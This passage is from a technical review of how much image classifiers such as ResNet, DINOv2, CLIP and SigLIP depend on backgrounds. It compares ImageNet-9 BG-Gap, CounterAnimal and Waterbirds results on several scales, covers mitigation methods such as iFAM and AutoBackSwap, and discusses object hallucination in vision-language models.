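| CounterAnimal | Photographs | CLIP's best and worst | 15 ImageNet-trained | 14.0 on average |
| CounterAnimal-I | Photographs | ResNet-50's best and worst | 28 CLIP models | 9.4 to 21.0 |

*Loss of accuracy in percentage points.*

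Waterbirds is a set of composite images that show land birds and water birds on both land and water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP lost 18.2 points on water birds shown on land and 8.6 points on land birds shown on water.

Harder backgrounds lower accuracy in both composites and unedited photographs, by roughly the same amount. CounterAnimal compares the best and worst backgrounds for each animal, so its result is most comparable to the gap between the easiest and hardest pairings in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Both gaps average 14.0 points for ImageNet-trained models. The exact match is a coincidence, because the tests use different objects, classifiers and sets of possible answers.

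The two kinds of test also have different weaknesses. CounterAnimal has no edited pictures, so rough edges from pasting can't explain its losses. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand contain the same cut-outs, so ImageNet-9's BG-Gap can't come from differences in pose or coat. It is therefore very unlikely that pasting alone explains the losses on composites, or that differences between the animals alone explain those on photographs.

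There is less agreement on how much of the loss is due to the background. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, 6.5 points of the loss disappeared. If that figure is about right, the background accounts for less than half of CLIP ViT-L/14's loss on CounterAnimal. A more reliable figure would require photographs of the same animal, in the same pose and at the same distance, in front of different backgrounds.

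## Do more accurate models depend on backgrounds less?

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues plotted the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models on each version of ImageNet-9 against the models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. More accurate models tended to do better on backgrounds without an object, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the object appeared on a background from the wrong class. The paper's abstract mentions only the second result, stating that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less.

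The two parts are compatible because a model can get better at recognising both water and fish. The background alone is then enough for more of its answers, even though fewer of them require it.

Xiao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the rise in background-only accuracy. Models may need backgrounds to reach their reported accuracy, or the networks and their training methods may favour background features, which engineers would then have to counteract deliberately. A simpler possibility is that a stronger network recognises more of everything in a picture, including the background.

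### The trend among five models

| Model | ImageNet | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3s | 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| Most accurate model | 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

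*ImageNet-trained models in order of ImageNet accuracy, from Xiao and colleagues.*

The gap doesn't fall steadily as accuracy rises. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but EfficientNet-b0's gap is twice as large. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap of the three most accurate models, even though it is the least accurate of them. The overall decline comes mainly from two compact networks, MobileNet-v3s and EfficientNet-b0, having larger gaps than the three larger networks. Five models are too few to show whether accuracy, size or training method is responsible.

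The evidence that better models get more from backgrounds alone is also uneven here, since EfficientNet-b0 has the lowest score on Only-BG-T. The scoring may contribute to this, because these models can answer with a class outside the nine. The five models trained on IN-9L don't have this problem, and their background-only accuracy rises steadily, from 41.5% for the least accurate model to 45.7% for the most accurate. Their accuracy on Mixed-Rand rises from 54.2% to 78.0%, so object recognition improves much more than background recognition across these models.

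### Why the choice of scale matters

An accuracy gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy rises, even if the background affects every model equally. Suppose swapping the background always reduces the right class's lead in score over its nearest rival by 2. A classifier that gave the right class a lead of 1 now gets the picture wrong, while one that gave it a lead of 5 still gets it right. The second classifier does better only because it recognised the object more clearly.

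An alternative is to compare how much the models' error rates grow in relative terms. From Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, MobileNet-v3s's error rate grows from 30.3% to 43.9%, a factor of 1.45, while the most accurate model's grows from 14.6% to 22.4%, a factor of 1.53. By this measure, the more accurate model is slightly more sensitive to the background.

Another alternative is to convert each accuracy *p* to log-odds,

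ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

and then subtract. The log-odds are 0 at an accuracy of 50%, about 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%, so the same step covers fewer percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%. A log-odds gap of 0.59, for example, amounts to 13.6 points for a model that scores 70% on Mixed-Same, 9.1 points at 85%, 3.7 at 95% and 0.8 at 99%.

| Models | BG-Gap in points | Growth in errors | Gap in log-odds |
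|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained, least accurate | 13.6 | × 1.45 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-trained, most accurate | 7.8 | × 1.53 | 0.52 |
| Trained on IN-9L, least accurate | 22.0 | × 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Trained on IN-9L, most accurate | 13.0 | × 2.44 | 1.05 |

*The effect of changing the background's class on three scales, calculated from the accuracies in Xiao and colleagues.*

If the most accurate ImageNet-trained model had the same log-odds gap as the least accurate one, its BG-Gap would be 8.9 points. Higher accuracy alone would therefore produce about four fifths of the fall from 13.6 to 7.8 points. The rest comes from a drop in the log-odds gap from 0.59 to 0.52. This drop has a standard error of roughly 0.05 under plausible assumptions about how many answers change in each direction, so it could easily be due to chance.

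Among the five models trained on IN-9L, the BG-Gap falls by 9 points from the least to the most accurate, but the log-odds gaps all lie between 1.00 and 1.06, with no trend. The same is true of the unedited photographs in CounterAnimal. AlexNet loses 20.3 points between animals on easy and hard backgrounds and ResNet-50 loses 15.4, but their log-odds gaps are nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.81.

The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points show how many extra mistakes a classifier will make on unusual backgrounds, and by that measure the more accurate models clearly do better. A test of whether networks have learned to give backgrounds less weight should also allow for the more accurate models being better at recognising objects. Using log-odds does this only roughly, because it means treating a background swap as subtracting the same amount from the log-odds whatever the starting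 accuracy.

EfficientNet-b0 has a larger gap than ResNet-50 on both scales, at 11.9 points versus 6.0, and 0.62 versus 0.37 in log-odds. Although these two networks are nearly equally accurate, their gaps differ more in log-odds than those of the least and most accurate of the five networks.

### Newer models on ImageNet-9

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) compared newer networks on the same test in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. They included DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn features from unlabeled pictures, and their own model, iFAM, which discards most of the background before classifying. The table also includes the three networks from *LeVLJEPA*, which were trained on captioned pictures.

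| Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap | Growth in errors | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 | × 1.59 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 | × 1.87 | 0.69 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 | × 2.18 | 0.84 |
| iFAM | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 | × 1.37 | 0.34 |
| InfoNCE | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 | × 2.14 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 | × 2.04 | 0.85 |
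| LeVLJEPA | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 | × 2.25 | 0.94 |

*Accuracies from Aniraj and colleagues (first four rows) and* *LeVLJEPA* *(last three). The last two columns are calculated from them.*

ResNet-152 has a smaller gap (4.7 points) than the most accurate model from 2020 (7.8 points), but both have a log-odds gap of 0.52. If the two teams scored their models in the same way, five years of progress made this kind of network better at recognising pasted objects but no less sensitive to the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe scored 84.6% on Mixed-Rand, a large improvement on the 76.3% scored by the one from 2020, although both scored about 96% on Original.

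Aniraj and colleagues found it surprising that the DINOv2 models had larger gaps than ResNet-152 and transformers trained only on ImageNet, and concluded that advanced pre-training doesn't inherently make a model robust to backgrounds. The two DINOv2 models' gaps are 1.3 and 0.6 points larger than ResNet-152's, differences too small to distinguish reliably from sampling error. But the results are still evidence against the idea that better general-purpose features automatically reduce reliance on backgrounds. The larger DINOv2 model has a smaller gap than the other in points but a larger one in log-odds.

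The ranking of the three captioned-image networks depends on the measure. LeVLJEPA has the smallest total loss from Original to Mixed-Rand, the second-smallest BG-Gap, and the largest gap in log-odds. Its total loss is smaller than SigLIP's only because it loses less from Original to Mixed-Same (5.95 points, compared with 7.03). The differences between the networks are too small to justify ranking them.

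All three have log-odds gaps close to those of the nine-class networks from 2020. Like those networks, they have output layers trained on nine broad classes with their usual backgrounds. This training may affect the gap more than the model's age or how it learned its features.

### Accuracy on the hardest backgrounds

The strongest evidence that more accurate models are less sensitive to backgrounds comes from *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, in which Karl Li searched for the most harmful pairing of object and background categories and compared each evaluation classifier's loss on that pairing with its ImageNet accuracy. The rank correlation, which is −1 if the order is exactly reversed, was −0.91 on the first image set and −0.80 on the new one.

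Compression near 100% can't easily explain this trend, because the classifiers averaged only about 50% on random pairings. MobileNetV3-Small, the least accurate evaluation classifier on ImageNet, fell from 33.1% to 23.2% on the first image set, a loss of 9.9 points or 0.49 in log-odds. With the same loss in log-odds, the average classifier would have lost 12 points, but it lost 7.4. Errors grew by a factor of 1.15 for both, but that measure isn't very informative when a classifier already gets two thirds of the pictures wrong.

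Li's method of selecting the pairing may contribute to the trend. He minimised the average accuracy of a group of weak and strong classifiers, so those whose accuracy varied most with the background had the most influence on the choice. If weaker classifiers vary more and share the same weaknesses, the selected pairing will be closer to the worst case for them than for the strong ones. Running the search with only strong classifiers would show how much this matters.

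More accurate classifiers also did better on the hard backgrounds. On the new image set, 79 of the 91 pairs of classifiers had a reliable order across all combinations of object and background, and Li found no pair whose order clearly reversed on the hardest combination. After a transformation that, like log-odds, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on the hardest combination, 0.87 with accuracy across all combinations and 0.66 with accuracy on the easiest. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a good guide to which of these classifiers will do best on hard backgrounds, but not to how much accuracy they will lose.

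#### Does more training data help?

Li also separated the evaluation classifiers by their training data, using the documentation published with each one.

| Training data | Classifiers | First image set | New image set | Third image set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes only | 15 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Further data | 5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

*Loss on the hardest pairing compared with all combinations, in percentage points, from* *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images**.*

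The groups differ by 2.5 to 4.8 points, and the difference is distinguishable from sampling error on all three image sets. This doesn't establish that the extra data caused the smaller losses, because only five models had extra data and the comparison doesn't hold accuracy, size or architecture constant. Models with more training data are often better in other ways.

Other results suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Xiao and colleagues found that adding photographs of the same nine classes hardly changed the BG-Gap. DINOv2 was trained on a much larger collection of unlabelled pictures, but its gap was no smaller than ResNet-152's. Extra data might help if it shows the same objects in more varied places, but none of these comparisons tests that directly.

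### Rankings that depend on the measurement

Some methods measure a model's response to a background while giving it only part of the information in a picture. You examined how stable such measurements are across his 72 classifiers. For each object, he started with one blurred image and turned it into the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions in nine stages. At each stage, he recorded the difference between the probabilities the classifier gave the true class in the two versions.

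The average size of these differences is the model's total response to the background. This total is the sum of three parts, defined by comparing each difference with the one between the finished pictures. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability 0.30 higher for the finished Mixed-Same picture than for the finished Mixed-Rand one. A difference of 0.20 in the same direction at an earlier stage then counts as *evidence*, and a difference of 0.10 in the opposite direction counts as *contradiction*. If the probabilities for the finished pictures differ by less than 0.02, all the earlier differences count as *fragility*.

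He then repeated the measurements, but revealed the same pictures patch by patch instead of gradually sharpening the whole image. The total response rose by about 80%, although the finished pictures were identical. Evidence barely changed, while contradiction grew about 1.8-fold and fragility more than fourfold.

The order of the models by total response changed too. The correlation between the two procedures' rankings was only 0.17 when the second background came from a random class and 0.26 when it came from the next class. When the models were ranked by evidence, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.77. The models differed enough to rank, because 48 of them had been trained on four different kinds of ImageNet-9 pictures to make them use backgrounds in different ways.

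This instability doesn't affect the BG-Gap, which uses only finished pictures. But when one model "responds more to backgrounds" than another on partly hidden or blurred images, the difference may come from how the models handle incomplete pictures.

The division into three parts seems to capture real differences in behaviour. Some cases had almost the same total response but different observed behaviour, such as switching to the background's class or reacting to blur and noise. In 96.4% of these cases, the largest of the three parts corresponded to a behaviour the model showed, compared with 35.0% using the total alone.

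### Equally accurate models can differ

Training can raise both accuracy and reliance on backgrounds. Aniraj and colleagues used two methods to train DINOv2 to distinguish 200 bird species. In one, they kept the network fixed and trained only an output layer. In the other, they adjusted the whole network. They tested both versions on ordinary photographs and on Waterbird200, which shows the birds on unusual backgrounds.

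| Version of DINOv2 | Ordinary photographs | Unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output layer trained | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Whole network trained | 91.6% | 68.4% |

*Accuracy on 200 species of bird, from Aniraj and colleagues.*

Adjusting the whole network raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.4 points but lowered it on unusual backgrounds by 8.2 points, probably because the network learned where each species usually appears. But the effect depends on the task. On Waterbirds, where the model only has to tell land birds from water birds, adjusting the whole of DINOv2 worked better on the hardest combinations of bird and background than earlier specialised methods.

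Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found another case in which networks with similar accuracy on familiar pictures differed on harder ones. They trained ResNet-50s on a version of Waterbirds in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water. For some of the networks, they also used heavy augmentation, which blends pictures together, pastes rectangles from one picture into another and changes colours. Accuracy on the validation pictures was about the same with and without it, but accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background fell from 33.4% to 15.9% with heavy augmentation. They suspect that the augmentation made the networks rely more on backgrounds, though they did not test why.

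#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make classifiers more robust. During training, an algorithm changes each photograph's pixels to cause an error, and the network learns to classify the altered photograph correctly. Engineers limit the total size of the change so that it is hard for people to see.

Xiao and colleagues included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 when they looked for the cause of ImageNet-trained models' small gaps, and found that the adversarial training did not help. This isn't very surprising, because a new background changes a large part of the picture by a large amount, and a network can resist tiny changes while still using water to recognise fish. However, this is one experiment, and adversarial training may affect other networks differently.

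Using finer classes barely reduced the gap and also lowered accuracy on Original. Of the methods Xiao and colleagues compared, only training on Mixed-Rand reduced the gap well below that of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The results were similar when they measured the effect of the background with Mixed-Next instead of Mixed-Rand.

### Training models to ignore backgrounds

Several newer methods reduce reliance on backgrounds deliberately, and they show that high accuracy does not require it.

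#### Removing the background before classification

iFAM, the model with the smallest gap in the table above, uses two networks. The first looks at the whole picture and marks the patches that seem to belong to the object. The second classifies the picture using only those patches. They train together with ordinary class labels, so nobody has to outline the objects.

Aniraj and colleagues contrast this with methods that apply the mask late, after a network has combined information from different parts of the picture. By then, the features at the object's position may contain information about the background. *Inference Dynamics* found the same problem when it overwrote the background's positions at late layers.

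To prevent this, iFAM changes how the second network's patches exchange information. A transformer gives every pair of patches a score and converts the scores to weights with an exponential function. iFAM sets the score to minus infinity if either patch is outside the mask, which makes the pair's weight exactly zero. The second network therefore can't receive information from the discarded patches.

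On ImageNet-9, iFAM scored 91.1% on Mixed-Rand, 4 points more than DINOv2 ViT-B. Although iFAM discards most of the background, it scored less than a point below DINOv2 on ordinary photographs, both on Original (97.5% compared with 98.1%) and on the full ImageNet (84.3% compared with 84.6%). This makes it unlikely that models need backgrounds to reach their current ImageNet accuracy, which was one of Xiao and colleagues' explanations.

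iFAM does still use the background in one way, because its first network needs to see it to find the object. A new background can change which patches that network marks, which may explain the remaining gap of 2.4 points. The masks also follow the edges of patches, so they can include strips of background around the object.

Aniraj and colleagues tested how much each part of the design contributed. Without the second network, accuracy on Waterbird200 fell from 86.1% to 76.0%. Replacing the strict mask with one that let through a little information from every patch lowered accuracy only to 85.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from classifying the selected patches separately. The main drawback is extra computation, since the model processes each picture twice.

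#### Swapping backgrounds during training

Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, changes the training pictures instead of the classifier. A small network learns to separate object from background using a few hundred pictures in which people have marked which patches contain the object. A second network fills the holes that the removed objects leave in the backgrounds, and the method then pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Unlike with iFAM, the finished classifier needs no extra step when it processes a new picture.

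On the version of Waterbirds with no unusual combinations of bird and background in the training set, AutoBackSwap raised accuracy on the hardest combination from 33.4% to 92.2%. It needed rough outlines for only 287 pictures. The best competing method reached 79.1%, even though it used exact outlines of the birds.

Filling the holes with scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour instead of using a neural network lowered accuracy only modestly. Marking too little of the bird did much more harm than marking too much. If the marked area leaves out a wing, the classifier has to learn from an incomplete bird, and the wing may remain in the background and reveal the class.

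The Waterbirds images are composites, so training on composites prepares the network for how the test images look as well as for unfamiliar backgrounds. A higher score on Waterbirds doesn't guarantee the same improvement on unedited photographs.

#### Teaching one representation for many backgrounds

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) applied a similar idea to CLIP and the related model SigLIP 2. These models convert a picture to a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. The object contributes to all of them, while the differences between the backgrounds tend to cancel out. The researchers then trained the models to produce this average embedding for the object on any background.

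The method depends on an embedding being roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas tested this with 300,000 composites. For each one, they added the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone, then measured how closely the sum matched the direction of the composite's embedding, with 1 meaning an exact match. Among transformers of similar size, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91, CLIP 0.82, a model trained on a larger version of ImageNet 0.75 and DINOv2 0.66.

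They take this as evidence that CLIP and SigLIP 2 encode backgrounds strongly, which may explain the models' errors. But a higher score doesn't by itself show that one model relies more on backgrounds than another. If a model gives all pictures fairly similar embeddings, the score will be high even for unrelated pictures. For example, if every pair of embeddings has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.84.

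Before this training, CLIP and SigLIP 2 classified 51.3% and 50.9% of Waterbirds images correctly in their worst combinations of bird and background when given only the class names. After the training, and with an added output layer trained only on birds in their usual habitats, accuracy in the worst combination exceeded 90%. Part of the gain comes from training the output layer, so Zaazou and Thomas also trained a comparison model on the same composites with ordinary labels. Their method did better than this model.

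One of their control experiments shows why a good score on composites can mislead. They replaced the averaged embeddings with two arbitrary targets, one for water birds and one for land birds. The model's accuracy in the worst combination was still 90.2% on composites like those it had trained on, but it fell as low as 11.7% on other, real-world tasks. The model had lost much of its ability to recognize objects while learning to ignore the backgrounds.

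### Multimodal chat models

Chat models that accept images can be told to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer tested this with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model from late 2025, and compared it with CLIP and SAM 3, a program that outlines objects named in text. None of the three was trained on the test's own images.

| Model | Waterbirds, all | Waterbirds, worst | Generated dogs, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
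| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% | 79.6 to 92.4% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% | 51.2 to 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 86.5% | 70.6% | 72.8 to 85.7% |

*Accuracy overall and in the worst combination of object and background, from Roder and Schweighofer. The last column gives the range over six versions of a test with four breeds of dog.*

Qwen3-VL-Thinking did much better than CLIP on Waterbirds, partly because of the instruction. Its accuracy dropped significantly without the instruction, so at least some of its reliance on backgrounds was avoidable. Even with the instruction, it misclassified 29.4% of the birds in its worst combination of bird type and background, compared with 13.5% overall.

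Some of those errors may not come from the background. A model may not have learned which species count as water birds, and some species may be harder to recognise than others. A fairer test would place the same birds on both backgrounds and count how many of the model's answers change.

The chat model was less accurate than CLIP in the worst combination on all six versions of the dog test. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the good results on this test to the large number of dog pictures that such models see in training, and to the weak natural association between breeds and places. For example, a labrador on a beach is no more unusual than a corgi on a beach. A model's reliance on backgrounds can therefore differ greatly between subjects, so its score on one subject does little to predict its scores on others.

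Chat models can also report objects that aren't in an image. *LeVLJEPA* tested this by connecting its three image networks to small language models and asking whether particular objects were present. The correct answer was "yes" half the time. With one of the language models, Llama-1B, the system using SigLIP answered "yes" far too often. Its rate of "yes" answers was off by 19.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for the system using LeVLJEPA, even though SigLIP had the slightly smaller BG-Gap.

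An object's usual surroundings could prompt some of these false answers, as when a desk leads a model to report a keyboard. But the system also answered "yes" 23.8 points too often with an untrained image network, so a general tendency to agree must account for much of the error. Separating the two causes requires pictures in which the object doesn't match the scene. Li describes ORIC, a 2026 benchmark that tests vision-language models with questions about COCO photographs of this kind.
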